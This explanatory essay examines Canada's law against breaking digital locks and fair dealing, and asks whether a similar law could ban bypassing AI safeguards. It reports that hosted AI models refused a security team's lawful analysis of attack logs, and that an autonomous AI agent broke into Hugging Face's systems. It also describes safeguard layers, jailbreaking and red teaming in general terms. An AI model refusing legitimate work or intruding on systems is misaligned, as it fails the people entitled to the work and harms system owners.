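# Digital-lock law as a model for banning the bypass of AI safeguards, and what happened to fair dealing in Canada

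## Digital locks, fair dealing and the safeguards on AI models

A digital lock, which lawyers call a technological protection measure, is a technology that controls access to a copyrighted work or restricts copying it. Many countries forbid breaking these locks. Canada has done so since 2012, in a statute that lists no exception for fair dealing, the right to use works without permission for purposes such as research and criticism. AI companies now fit their models with safeguards that look similar to digital locks. These safeguards are meant to stop a system from giving output its developer has disallowed, and some users try to get around them. Could the law forbid bypassing AI safeguards in the same way, and what would people with lawful reasons for bypassing them lose?

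Canada is a good place to look for an answer because its highest court called fair dealing a user's right eight years before the ban on breaking digital locks took effect in 2012. Since then, a strong right to use works and a strong ban on breaking locks have had to coexist in the Copyright Act.

### What a lock ban forbids

Digital locks come in two kinds. An access control determines whether a person can open, read or run a work at all. For example, a scrambled film disc plays only in a machine that holds the right key. A copy control lets the person open the work but restricts what they can do with it, as when an e-book reading app blocks copying and printing. The Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985) makes the same distinction in a two-part definition, and both parts require the technology to be "effective" in the ordinary course of its operation.

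Passwords are a less certain example of a digital lock than scrambled discs. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), a review of exceptions to the American ban on bypassing digital locks, treats a login system as a standard example of an access control. But Canada's Federal Court found that year that neither a password nor a paywall is a lock in itself, according to a summary by the law firm Smart & Biggar.

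To circumvent a lock is to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the copyright owner's authority. A lock ban makes that unlawful in itself, whether or not anyone goes on to infringe copyright. Such a law can reach three things:

- the act, as when a film scholar unscrambles a disc to take a clip from it;
- the service, as when a shop unscrambles discs for its customers;
- the tool, as when a company sells a program that does the unscrambling.

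The prohibitions on services and tools together make up the tool ban. A legislature can adopt some of the prohibitions without the others, and it can treat the two kinds of lock differently. Canada's *Copyright Act*, for instance, forbids breaking a lock only when it is an access control, but applies its tool ban to both kinds. The tool ban probably matters more to most people than the ban on breaking locks, because someone whom the law allows to break a lock still needs a tool or service to do it. Few film scholars, for example, can write their own unscrambling program.

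These laws are stricter than the international duty behind them. In December 1996, member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) adopted the WIPO Copyright Treaty. Article 11 requires "adequate legal protection and effective legal remedies" against circumvention, but it does not define "adequate" or mention tools or services. It covers only locks that authors use in exercising their copyright and that restrict acts "not authorized by the authors concerned or permitted by law". On a natural reading, a country could therefore let people break a lock to do something copyright law already permits. Other parts of the treaty support this reading. Article 14 has each country adopt measures "in accordance with their legal systems", an agreed statement to Article 10 allows new exceptions suited to digital networks, and the preamble refers to a balance with "education, research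 and access to information". The treaty does not require countries to protect AI safeguards, because the duty concerns authors' rights in their works. A legislature would therefore be free to decide whether to ban bypassing safeguards, and how narrow to make the ban.

### Fair dealing as a user's right

The leading Canadian case concerned photocopies. The Law Society of Upper Canada, which regulates Ontario's lawyers, ran a library in Toronto whose staff copied judgments and articles on request for lawyers, judges and other researchers. Legal publishers sued in 1993, and the Supreme Court of Canada ruled for the Law Society in *CCH Canadian Ltd. v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004).

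Under the court's two-step test, the person who copied must prove first that the use served a purpose on the statutory list, and then that it was fair. In 2004 the listed purposes were research, private study, criticism, review and news reporting. Parliament added education, parody and satire in 2012, in the same statute that created the ban on bypassing digital locks. For criticism, review and news reporting, the *Copyright Act* also requires the user to name the source, and the author if the source gives one. The court read the purposes generously, so "research" covers a lawyer preparing a case for a paying client and need not be private or non-commercial.

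For the second step the Act gives no definition of "fair", so the court adopted six factors:

- The purpose of the dealing. Courts look for the user's real motive, and research for profit may be less fair than research for charity.
- Its character, meaning what the person did with the work. Handing out many copies tends to be unfair. Making a single copy and destroying it after use tends the other way, and the custom of a trade can count too.
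- The amount taken, and how important that part is. Copying a whole work can be fair: a critic may have no other way to discuss a photograph, and a researcher may need an entire judgment.
- Alternatives. A court asks whether an equivalent free of copyright was available and whether the use was reasonably necessary to its purpose.
- The nature of the work. Copying an unpublished work may be fairer because it can spread the work more widely, but confidentiality counts against the user.
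- The effect on the work, chiefly whether the copy competes with the original in the market. The court called this important but neither the only factor nor the most important one.

Not all six will matter in every case, and the court left room for others.

The judgment is famous for describing fair dealing as "a user's right". The court meant that fair dealing marks one of the limits of copyright and is more than an excuse for infringing it, so judges must not read the exception narrowly. It quoted the copyright scholar David Vaver: "User rights are not just loopholes." One weakness of the right is that the burden of proof stays with the user. The *Brace Lecture* (2024), a talk published by the Copyright Society, defines user rights as rights to use a work without interference from the copyright owner. A digital lock is hard to reconcile with that definition because it stops the copying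 before any court can ask whether it would be fair, and it stops critics as well as pirates. A ban on circumvention without exceptions makes it illegal to bypass the lock even when the copying would be fair.

Fair use, the United States counterpart, is broader. It has no closed list of purposes, and courts decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. These factors don't include naming the source, which Canada requires for criticism, review and news reporting, and according to the *Brace Lecture*, doing so rarely matters in the United States.

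### The layers of AI safeguards

AI companies restrict what their models will produce for several reasons, but the gravest concern is that a model could help someone do serious harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A chatbot on the web usually has several safeguards that work in quite different ways.

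The outermost layer of safeguards controls who can use a model and how often. A user opens an account, accepts terms of service and supplies a password or other credential with each session, and the provider can suspend the account. A rate limit caps the number of requests a user can send in a given period. Neither account controls nor rate limits need to examine what the user asks for.

An input filter is a program that checks a user's message, or prompt, before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks the model's answer before it reaches the user. Some filters look for banned words, some are classifiers (programs trained to sort text into allowed and disallowed), and some use a second language model to judge the text. Filters block some acceptable requests and miss some harmful content. The U.S. Copyright Office cites a test of 200 requests, described by Nvidia in 2023, in which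 a filter blocked 97 to 99 percent of the harmful requests but also 2 to 5 percent of the helpful ones. It also cites a 2023 study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60 percent of phishing-related content, even though nobody was trying to evade them. Those rates are old and are weak evidence about current products, but lawful requests are still refused, as a security team discovered in July 2026.

A third layer consists of instructions hidden from the user, often called a system prompt, which the company running the service adds to what the user wrote. The company might instruct the model to act as a helpful assistant and avoid harmful answers, but the instructions work only to the extent that the model follows them.

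In refusal training, the developer trains a model further after its initial training so that it tends to decline certain requests. This changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The tendency is spread through the model, with no separate part that a person could switch off. It makes disallowed output less likely but doesn't rule it out. Of all these layers, the American office considered only the account login a true access control, which is an early sign that digital-lock law fits AI safeguards poorly.

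Developers layer safeguards so that one failure does not let everything through. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth. It reports that resistance to attack improved during 2025, but that sophisticated attackers in tests still got past safeguards about half of the time when given ten attempts. Much of the appeal of a legal ban is that, if engineering cannot prevent every bypass, the threat of a lawsuit or a fine may deter some people from trying.

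Jailbreaking an AI system means getting it to give output that its safeguards are meant to prevent. In digital-lock law, the word has an older meaning, which is gaining access to the operating system of a phone or other device to install or remove software against the maker's restrictions. The two activities have little in common beyond the name, and an exception for one does not automatically cover the other.

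Red teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find and report its weaknesses. Red teamers often jailbreak an AI model to learn whether its safeguards hold. The same prompt, typed into the same chatbot, can therefore be an attempt to obtain something dangerous or part of a safety test, depending on the person's purpose and what they do with the answer. Courts weigh similar factors when deciding whether copying is fair dealing, but a ban on the bare act of bypassing a safeguard would apply regardless of them.

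### Who controls the safeguards

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and users can reach it only through the provider's service, by sending text in and getting text back. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, also called weights, and then run and alter the model. Who controls each layer depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

| Layer | Hosted model | Open-weight model on the user's own machine |
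|---|---|---|
| Accounts and rate limits | The provider sets and enforces them | None, unless the person running the model adds them |
| Input and output filters | The provider runs them; other companies in the chain may add their own | The person running the model can add them or switch them off |
| Hidden instructions | The provider or the application builder writes them | The person running the model writes, changes or omits them |
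| Refusal training | The developer does it, and the weights stay out of users' hands | It comes with the weights, but anyone holding them can alter it by further training |

Even when a model is hosted, "the provider" may be several companies. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that operate while models are in use, reports that Anthropic runs safety classifiers on its own servers that can refuse a request. When customers reach Anthropic's models through Google's cloud platform, Google adds its own filter for suspected child abuse images. OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents supplies a framework for filters but leaves the rules to whoever builds the application. The survey also notes that Anthropic's use policy allows contractual exceptions for certain government customers. Canadian lock law depends on the authority of one party, the copyright owner. A safeguard law would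 first have to settle whose permission counts when a developer, a cloud platform and an application builder have each added a layer, and what happens when one permits a test that another forbids.

Open-weight models pose a problem because the person bypassing the safeguard may also be the person running it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards on these models as trivial to disable, and researchers are still looking for ways to make the models themselves resist harmful retraining. It also says the best open-weight models are only several months behind the leading proprietary ones, so the problem extends to highly capable models. It lists safety research among the benefits of open-weight models. One reason, according to a paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that academic researchers submitted to the American office, is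 that independent testers concentrated on Meta's open models because they could work on their own machines without losing an account.

Security teams have found a similar use for them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes a case from July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. Its responders first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack with leading hosted models. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands, which triggered their safeguards against cyberattacks. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran itself, which also kept the evidence in house.

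No law stood in the responders' way, and they did not need to jailbreak anything because they could use an open-weight model instead. A ban covering only hosted services would not have affected that option, but a ban that treated running an open-weight model without filters as a bypass might have made it legally doubtful. OpenAI linked the intrusion to internal security tests that it had run with reduced safeguards, which a developer can authorise for itself but an outside tester cannot. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a vetted self-hosted model ready for the work that hosted models reject.

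## Bill C-11: how Canada banned breaking digital locks

Canada needed four bills to ban the breaking of digital locks. The first three, C-60, C-61 and C-32, were introduced in 2005, 2008 and 2010, and each lapsed when Parliament was dissolved for an election. The Conservative government, which now had a majority in the House of Commons, introduced the fourth, Bill C-11 or the Copyright Modernization Act, in September 2011. The House passed it by 158 votes to 135 on 18 June 2012, according to myparliament.ca's *Bill C-11* (2012). It received royal assent on 29 June, as the Parliament of Canada's *An Act to amend the Copyright Act* (2012) records.

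The government's stated reasons were mostly international. The preamble to C-32 said that the 1996 WIPO treaties contained norms that Canadian law did not yet fully reflect, and that copyright protection improves when countries coordinate (Parliament of Canada). Opposition members blamed pressure from the United States. One told the House in November 2011 that the Conservatives had "caved to their U.S. buddies again" (openparliament.ca, 2011). Geoff Regan, a Liberal, told the committee studying the bill that American corporate interests were driving it and that WikiLeaks had published evidence of this (House of Commons, *Legislative Committee on Bill C-11*, 2012). He named no particular document, so his remark is only weak evidence. But the treaties cannot fully explain the bill either, because they did not require a ban this strict.

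C-11 gave copyright owners the lock ban. It gave users the three new fair dealing purposes, and let them record television to watch later and move works they had bought from one format to another. The speaker who complained of American influence also called the users' gains "moot" wherever there was a digital lock. According to openparliament.ca's *Copyright Modernization Act*, the House defeated a motion to reject the whole bill two weeks later. One of the motion's stated reasons was the bill's "overly-restrictive digital lock provisions".

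### The text of sections 41 and 41.1

Under section 41, an access control must be a technology "whose use is authorized by the copyright owner". A copy control must restrict an act that the Copyright Act reserves to the owner, such as copying, or one for which the user has to pay. The Act does not reserve reading a book or watching a film at home, so an access control lets the owner control something that copyright does not cover. Access controls also get stronger protection than copy controls. In 2024 Parliament added computer programs by name to the definition of an access control, as the Government of Canada's current text shows.

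The Act defines circumvention separately for access controls and copy controls. The definition for access controls gives descrambling and decryption as examples, and it excludes anything done with the copyright owner's authority. The definition for copy controls has neither the examples nor the exclusion.

In section 41.1 of the Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-11*, paragraph (a) bans breaking access controls, paragraph (b) bans services for breaking them, and paragraph (c) bans tools for breaking them. Paragraph (a) applies regardless of the person's purpose, knowledge or profit, and does not mention infringement. Paragraph (c) covers making and importing tools as well as selling them.

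A service or tool is illegal if it meets any of three tests: its main purpose is circumvention, it has no other commercially significant use, or the supplier markets it for circumvention. An ordinary computer is legal because it meets none of them, even though people use computers to break locks. A program with many lawful uses becomes illegal if its seller advertises it as a way to unlock films.

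No paragraph of section 41.1 forbids circumventing a copy control. Suppose a student opens an e-book in the publisher's app, which displays the text but blocks copying. If she defeats the block to quote a passage in an essay, she does not break the section, and if the quotation is fair dealing, she does not infringe copyright either. But paragraphs (b) and (c) cover both kinds of lock, so nobody may sell her a program designed to defeat the block. On a literal reading, she may not write one for herself either, because paragraph (c) forbids the "manufacture" of such technology and contains no exception for personal use.

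The owner of a locked work can sue a person who circumvents the access control and seek the same remedies as in a copyright case, including an injunction and damages. Suppliers of circumvention services and tools face more potential plaintiffs, since every owner whose lock "has been or could be circumvented" as a result can sue them. An owner doesn't have to show that anyone used the tool.

The law limits what copyright owners can recover from some defendants. In Canadian copyright cases, an owner can often choose statutory damages, which a court awards within a preset range without proof of actual loss. Drew Olsen, an official at the Department of Canadian Heritage, explained this to the House of Commons committee. The owner can't choose statutory damages against an individual who broke a lock "only for his or her own private purposes", and would have to prove actual losses instead. That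 would be hard to do against one person who copied a film they had already bought, and the award would probably be small. Courts can also reduce damages for a defendant who did not know, and had no reason to know, that the conduct was illegal. If such a defendant is a library, archive, museum or educational institution, the owner can get only an injunction.

Breaking a lock is a crime only when someone does it "knowingly and for commercial purposes", and the offence does not apply to people acting for a library, archive, museum or educational institution. According to the Government of Canada's text, the maximum penalty is a $1,000,000 fine and five years in prison on indictment, the procedure for serious cases, or a $25,000 fine and six months on summary conviction. Opposition members overlooked these limits in the debate. Regan told the committee that a mother who moved a film she had paid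 for onto a tablet for her child would be "a criminal", but she would not be, because she has no commercial purpose. She would still be breaking the law, though at little risk in practice.

### A critic's clip from an encrypted disc

People who publish are in a worse position than people who copy films at home. A critic who has bought a film on an encrypted disc may want to put thirty seconds of it in an online video review, to show that the director borrowed a scene from an older film. Criticism is a fair dealing purpose. The clip is short and does not compete with the film, and she names the film and its director, so a court would very likely find the copying fair.

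Her disc player decrypts the film with the copyright owner's authority. To extract the clip, she runs a program that decrypts it without that authority. The statute lists decrypting an encrypted work as an example of circumvention, so she breaks paragraph (a) as soon as the program runs, before she has chosen which thirty seconds to use. This is true even though she paid for the disc and could already watch the film.

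The freedom to circumvent copy controls does not help her either. She wants only to copy the film, but the encryption that prevents copying also controls access, and the law treats it as an access control. Any copyright owner can get the stronger protection the law gives access controls by using a technology that controls both access and copying.

If the owner sues, the limit on statutory damages probably doesn't protect her, because publishing a review is hard to describe as a private purpose. She can't easily plead ignorance if she knows how the disc works. If the review earns money, her conduct might even fit the wording of the criminal offence, though a prosecution over a thirty-second clip is hard to imagine. The company that supplied her program is also liable, and to many more owners than she is.

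She could instead play the disc normally and film the screen. This seems to be legal because the player decrypts the disc with the copyright owner's authority, although an owner might argue that she had "avoided" the lock. The picture would be worse, which matters if her point is about lighting or colour. She could also look for an unlocked copy or ask the film's distributor for the clip. But a distributor has little reason to help a hostile reviewer, and fair dealing exists partly so that critics do not need permission.

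### Does the ban nullify fair dealing?

Critics of C-11 argued that the critic's problem was general. Their argument can be put in four steps:

1. Circumventing an access control is unlawful even when nobody infringes copyright.
2. The Act lists the permitted reasons for circumvention, and fair dealing is not among them.
3. The copyright owner chooses which works to lock.
4. Therefore the owner decides whether anyone can use the right of fair dealing.

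In June 2012, Charlie Angus, who led for the New Democratic Party (NDP) on the bill, told the House that Parliament defines citizens' rights and that there could not be "a two-tiered set of rights", in which a person has a right until a company uses software to take it away. He argued that a lock is only an "adjunct" to a right, which exists to help creators enforce copyright and should not give them more than copyright does.

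Nobody disputed that the bill made breaking a digital lock unlawful even when no copyright was infringed. The government defended this as necessary. Dean Del Mastro, a Conservative, told the committee that the music industry had reported some $800 million in missing revenue and the film industry more than $1 billion. He also said that Google and the video game industry's association, among others, had indicated that they would invest more in Canada if the law protected locks. He called people "blissfully naive" if they thought the law could allow circumvention for non-infringing purposes without enabling piracy.

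A flat ban is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on purpose, because once someone has removed a lock, the unlocked copy can go anywhere, and the owner usually cannot tell why the person removed it. But Del Mastro's figures do little to support this argument. They are the industries' own numbers, and they do not separate out losses caused by people who broke locks for lawful reasons, the only people a flat ban covers that a narrower one would not. Andrew Cash of the NDP pointed out that Del Mastro had not attributed the music industry's loss to piracy. Regan asked whether anyone expected the bill to bring the money back, and the committee went to a vote without an answer. Angus noted that the penalties for infringement would remain whatever happened to the lock ban, so a pirate who broke a lock would still be liable for the copying.

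Mike Lake, another Conservative, quoted an industry witness who gave the committee a better argument for digital locks, which is that they make new services possible. A subscription service can rent out thousands of films cheaply only if customers can't keep them all, so users as a whole may get more works at lower prices. This seems a good reason to protect locks against people who want to keep films they have rented, but a much weaker reason to stop a critic from copying a thirty-second clip.

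As enacted, the Act had eight exceptions, for matters such as encryption research, security testing and access for people with perceptual disabilities. None is for fair dealing, so criticism, news reporting and research in general are not covered. Under section 41.21, the federal cabinet can add exceptions by regulation, without a new statute, though some opposition members spoke as if the list were final. Parliament evidently foresaw the problem, because it required cabinet to consider, among other factors, whether the ban could harm "criticism, review, news reporting, commentary, parody, satire, teaching, scholarship or research".

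Lake asked officials to explain this power to the committee, presumably to reassure its members. Olsen said that cabinet would normally publish a draft regulation for comment before approving it. Regan still concluded that the power could not help the mother with the tablet or an archive with a locked disc, because one factor refers to "authorized" rather than "lawful" uses. That reading seems too narrow. The factors are for cabinet to weigh, and they include criticism and research by name as well as "any other relevant factor".

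The power has two more serious weaknesses. Cabinet "may" make regulations but never has to, and the section gives critics and archives no way to force a decision. The power to help researchers and critics also applies only to the ban on breaking locks, so the bans on services and tools would remain. Cabinet could allow every film critic in Canada to decrypt discs, but selling them the program to do it would still be illegal. Cabinet can get round this by requiring copyright owners to give access to people who benefit from a new exception. Olsen described that as help for people covered by the existing eight exceptions, but the text covers only exceptions that cabinet has added.

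The Act sets no limit on which works an owner may lock. A publisher can lock a textbook, a collection of old photographs or the only recording of an event without showing that piracy is a problem. Del Mastro replied that the market would restrain owners. He said he had bought hundreds of CDs and DVDs and would stop buying them if he was not allowed to move them to other formats. Angus objected that the rule of law does not let "a corporate algorithm" decide whether people can use their rights.

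The market argument works fairly well for features that many buyers want. If millions of people want to play a film on a tablet, sellers will lose money by preventing it. But critics and historians are a tiny share of customers, so sellers lose almost nothing by ignoring them. The argument also depends on buyers knowing about a lock before they pay. Elizabeth May, the leader of the Green Party, proposed a visible notice on locked works that would list, among other things, any limits on fair dealing. The House rejected this by 245 votes to 39, with the NDP and the Conservatives both voting against it, according to the House of Commons' *Journals* (2012).

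Market pressure doesn't help when a work has no substitute. Nancy Marrelli of the Canadian Council of Archives gave the committee a fictional example, which Regan read back to it. A small-town archive holds the only surviving disc about the local stove factory, with interviews, photographs and film. The group that made it has disbanded, and a fire destroyed the original material. The disc is locked and will soon be unreadable, and the archive can't find anyone to ask for permission. The archive would not be committing a crime by breaking the lock, and vanished owners are unlikely to sue. But a public institution may be unwilling to break the law in the hope that nobody will notice, and it would still need somebody to supply the tool.

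An owner who locks a work can control whether a user may lawfully make an exact copy from the locked source, but does not fully control fair dealing. Fair dealing has always been a defence to a claim of infringement, and it never obliged an owner to hand over a work in the most convenient form. A reviewer of a locked e-book can still type out a paragraph, and a film critic can describe a scene or film the screen. The Act also leaves people free to defeat locks that only restrict copying.

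Users lose very little from this when a novel is available both in print and as an e-book, but they can lose nearly everything when a work exists only behind an access control, as with the factory disc. The nullification argument is therefore strongest for works that people cannot get in an unlocked form, which are likely to become more common as publishers move from selling copies to selling access. All this assumes that courts apply the text as written. Litigation over a news site's paywall later raised the question of whether they may read fair dealing back into it.

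### The amendments that would have linked the ban to infringement

Opposition members tried several times to amend the bill so that circumvention would be unlawful only when done to infringe copyright. On 13 March 2012 the committee voted on three such amendments within about twenty minutes. May tried again in the full House on 15 May and proposed a way for people with lawful purposes to get expert help.

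| Proposal | Presented by | What it would have done | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDP-14, identical to a Liberal amendment | Charlie Angus, NDP | Tied the lock ban to copyright infringement | Defeated in committee, 7 to 5 |
| NDP-15, identical to a Liberal amendment | Pierre Dionne Labelle, NDP | Completed the link by adding the person's intent | Defeated in committee, 7 to 5 |
| NDP-16 | Andrew Cash, NDP | Allowed circumvention for any lawful purpose | Defeated in committee, 7 to 5 |
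| Motion 9 | Elizabeth May, Green | Limited the ban to circumvention for the purpose of infringement | Defeated in the House, 150 to 135 |
| Motion 13 | Elizabeth May, Green | Let a "qualified person" break locks for people entitled to do so | Defeated in the House, 149 to 135 |

The government had enough votes to defeat all of these proposals, and it limited debate. On 15 May the House voted, 148 to 130, to allow only one more day for the report stage, when members consider a committee's version of a bill. It then rejected May's motions the same day. The margins reflect party discipline more than the merits of the proposals. Still, the NDP, the Liberals and May had all supported a link to infringement, so Parliament left it out of the Act deliberately.

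Two law professors had helped to shape these proposals. Michael Geist had suggested linking circumvention to infringement either by limiting the definition to infringing purposes or by keeping the broad definition and adding an exception for lawful ones. In an exchange reproduced on openparliament.ca, Regan asked the other professor, Jeremy de Beer, which he preferred. De Beer pointed to New Zealand, whose law protected only locks on copyright works and treated circumvention for lawful purposes as legitimate.

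The choice between the two methods matters because the bans on services and tools use the same definition of circumvention. If circumvention means breaking a lock in order to infringe, then a program for making lawful clips is not a circumvention tool, and its maker can sell it. But the same program will also copy the whole film, and a seller could advertise it to critics while knowing that most customers were not critics. Adding an exception to paragraph (a) alone would avoid that problem, but critics would then be allowed to break the lock and unable to buy a tool to do it. Del Mastro did not distinguish between the two methods, but his warning about piracy has some force against the first and much less against the second, which would leave the tool ban intact.

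May's Motion 13 was a compromise between the two. It would have let a qualified person, as defined by cabinet in regulations, break a lock on behalf of someone legally entitled to do so. Suppliers could have sold tools to qualified people. The work could not be an infringing copy, and cabinet could have required qualified people to keep records of what they did. This would have been slower and more expensive for users than a general right to circumvent, but it met the government's main objection because the tools would not have gone on open sale. The motion covered only people whom the Act already allowed to break locks, so a film critic who wanted a clip would also have needed Motion 9 or something like it. With both in place, she could have gone to a qualified technician for the clip.

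May also tried to fix the weakness in the power to make exceptions. Her Motion 21 would have let the Copyright Board, the tribunal that sets royalties, exempt a lock or order an owner to provide access. Users could have applied to the Board, and an order would have lasted five years unless renewed. The House rejected this motion too, so the power to make exceptions stayed with cabinet.

Opponents raised two further objections. De Beer told the House of Commons committee that the ban contradicted other parts of the Act, which lets Canadians copy music for private use and funds payments to musicians through a levy on consumers. If the law permits private copying, he argued, people should be able to do it whether or not a lock is in the way. Dionne Labelle questioned whether Parliament had the power to enact the ban. In Canada the federal government legislates on copyright, while contracts are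 mainly a provincial matter, and he argued that locks often enforce the terms of a contract between seller and buyer. Requiring a link to infringement would have weakened this objection by keeping the ban close to copyright. Without that link, the ban can apply where no copyright issue arises. A federal ban on bypassing AI safeguards would probably need a constitutional basis other than copyright.

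Supporters of the bill also argued that Parliament could correct any mistakes. In a speech available on openparliament.ca, the Conservative member for Kelowna—Lake Country told the House that changes could follow if the balance was upset. C-11 required Parliament to review the Act every five years, but not to fix any problems it found. In June 2024, twelve years after the bill passed, the Government of Canada's official text of section 41.1 still had its original wording.

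## Nintendo v. King and the exceptions for research, security and repair

Canada's ban on breaking digital locks took effect on 7 November 2012. A little over four years later, in *Nintendo of America Inc. v. King* (2017), the Federal Court applied it to a shop that sold devices for playing pirated video games. The case raised new questions about the ban, and the court decided all of them in favour of copyright owners. The case also shows how much a supplier of tools can lose when no exception applies.

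### Game copiers and mod chips

Go Cyber Shopping (2005) Ltd., which had a store in Ontario and several websites, advertised game copiers and mod chips from at least 2013. A game copier imitates the game cards for Nintendo's handheld consoles, the DS and 3DS, so that the console runs downloaded games. A mod chip goes inside a Wii, Nintendo's home console, and lets it run unauthorised copies of games. The shop sold and installed the chips. Nintendo sued the company and Jeramie King, who settled, so the judgment concerns only the company.

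The court began with the definition of a digital lock, which covers "any effective technology, device or component". It inferred from this open wording that Parliament wanted copyright owners to be able to protect their business models with any technological tool they had. An access control could therefore be "effective" even if it created no barrier to copying. Every measure that Nintendo relied on qualified, including three on the handheld consoles. Besides stopping piracy, Nintendo's measures prevent people from installing any software that Nintendo hasn't authorised, but the court did not treat this as a reason to protect them less.

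The court read "circumvent" broadly, in its plain meaning, because the Act's list of verbs includes "avoid" and "bypass". So a person can circumvent a lock without damaging or removing it. A game copier works by resembling a genuine card, and the court accepted that the copiers circumvented all three handheld locks. Judges would probably read the same verbs just as broadly in a ban on bypassing AI safeguards.

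The company had broken all three paragraphs of section 41.1. It sold game copiers, contrary to paragraph (c), and admitted that they had no commercially significant use except circumvention. Its mod chip business was a circumvention service, contrary to paragraph (b). It also circumvented a lock itself by installing a chip in a Wii, contrary to paragraph (a).

The company's defence was interoperability, which means making one program work with another. It said it sold and installed its devices so that Nintendo's consoles could run "home-brew" software written by hobbyists. The company had the burden of proof, and the court found the claim unfounded. The wording of the exception helps explain this finding, because anyone who supplies tools to others must do so "only for that purpose", and the evidence showed that the company knew its customers were using the copiers to play pirated games.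 A supplier whose customers were hobbyists would have a better case, but it would still have to prove its purpose in court.

Nintendo asked for statutory damages, and the court awarded the maximum of $20,000 per work because of the company's bad faith and the need to deter others:

- for circumvention, 585 games × $20,000 = $11,700,000;
- for copyright infringement, 3 sets of code and data used in the locks × $20,000 = $60,000;
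- punitive damages of $1,000,000.

The total was $12,760,000. The court also granted an injunction, ordered the company to hand over the infringing goods and awarded Nintendo elevated costs.

The 585 games are those that the company's devices could open, regardless of how many devices it sold or how many games its customers copied. Statutory damages for circumvention were thus 195 times those for the infringement the court found. The same way of counting could apply to any supplier who has no exception to rely on. A court would probably award much less per work against someone who had acted in good faith, but even $1,000 per work would have come to $585,000.

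### Who can use the research exceptions

The original eight exceptions are in sections 41.11 to 41.18. Three of them help broadcasters, people with perceptual disabilities, and people who break a lock on a phone to reach a telecommunications service, and have little to do with research. The exception for law enforcement and national security is the most generous. It requires no consent or notice, and it lets investigators and security agencies use outside suppliers of tools and services. A government laboratory that tested a locked system to protect national security could probably rely on this exception, but an ordinary university team could not.

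Private researchers have the other four. The Government of Canada's current text treats consent and tools differently in each.

| Purpose | Consent or notice | Tools | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption research | The researcher must inform the copyright owner | The researcher may make tools, but may share them only with collaborators | No exception |
| Security testing | The owner or administrator of the computer, system or network must consent | The tester may make or import tools, and suppliers may provide them to the tester | Others may provide services to the tester |
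| Interoperability | None | Anyone may make, import or provide tools, but only for making two programs work together | Anyone may provide services for making two programs work together |
| Finding and stopping the collection of personal information | None | Anyone may make, import or provide tools that do not "unduly impair" the lock | Anyone may provide services that do not "unduly impair" the lock |

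The exception for encryption research covers circumvention only "by means of decryption". The researcher must have obtained the work lawfully, and the research must be impractical without breaking the lock. She must inform the copyright owner, who cannot veto the research. She loses the exception if she infringes copyright or breaks any other federal or provincial statute.

A university cryptographer studying how well a film service encrypts its films could use this exception. She could write a decryption program and give it to a collaborator at another university. But she couldn't give it to a rival team that wanted to check her results, because they aren't collaborating with her. She also couldn't hire a firm that decrypts films as a service. A film historian couldn't use the exception, because he isn't researching encryption.

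The exception for security testing applies if the owner or administrator of the computer, system or network consents and the sole purpose is to assess its vulnerability or correct security flaws. The copyright owner does not need to consent. A hospital could hire a firm to break the locks on software in its own equipment and look for flaws, even if the software company objected. People who test their own laptops presumably meet the consent requirement.

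An online service runs on the provider's machines, so an outsider needs the provider's permission to test it. If a law on AI safeguards copied this exception, researchers would need a company's consent to test its hosted model, but nobody's consent to test an open-weight model on their own computers. The exception would help in-house teams and the testers they hire, but would do little for independent researchers whose findings might embarrass the provider.

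Security and encryption researchers often have to copy a program to test it. Separate exceptions, in the part of the Act on infringement, permit this on similar conditions. If the research reveals a security flaw in a program and the researcher intends to publish it, she must first give the copyright owner adequate notice of the flaw and of her plan to publish. Under the Government of Canada's text, she can skip the notice if the public interest in publishing without it outweighs the owner's interest in being notified. She loses the permission to copy if she uses or discloses what she learned to commit a crime under the Criminal Code.

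If a researcher does not give adequate notice, she loses the special permission to copy the program. Unless fair dealing or another exception covers the copying, she has infringed copyright and so also loses her permission to break the lock. The Act does not define "adequate". She also has to judge the public interest herself, and a court may later disagree.

Parliament attached conditions in response to a concern, raised while a committee was studying Bill C-11, that the new exceptions could make it harder to deter people from exploiting vulnerabilities in networks and mobile devices. The record on openparliament.ca shows an official explaining that an amendment would add safeguards against this. AI testing raises a similar concern, because a method that exposes a weak safeguard can also help someone exploit the weakness. The disclosure rule seems sensible because it regulates what researchers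 do with a discovery without stopping them from making it.

The interoperability exception was already fairly generous in the Government of Canada's 2012 version. A person who owned a program or had a licence to use it could break its lock for the "sole purpose" of learning how to make it work with another program, and could share what she learned for the same purpose. She lost the exception if she infringed copyright, and she lost the permission to share information if she broke any other statute. Software companies are the obvious users. A researcher could arguably rely on the exception to connect a locked program to her own measuring software, though after the Nintendo case she would want good evidence that this was her real purpose.

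The personal information exception lets people find out whether a locked product allows the collection or communication of personal information, and stop it if so. It applies if there is no notice that using the product will let a third party collect and pass on the user's information, or if there is a notice but users can't refuse the collection without losing some use of the product. Unlike the other three exceptions, it has no clause withdrawing it from someone who infringes copyright. It would suit a privacy researcher who suspects an e-book app is reporting what people read.

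The exception is less useful for catching a dishonest company. Suppose the app has a notice and a button for refusing collection, but the researcher suspects that the button does nothing. If she is right, the exception probably applies, because users have no real way to refuse. But she may have to break the lock to find out, and the exception doesn't apply if she is wrong.

All four exceptions are for people who study how a product works. None allows a researcher to break a lock to study the content of a work. For example, a linguist who wants to compare the vocabulary of a thousand locked e-books is doing research, which is a fair dealing purpose, but none of the exceptions applies.

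### Bill C-244 and repair

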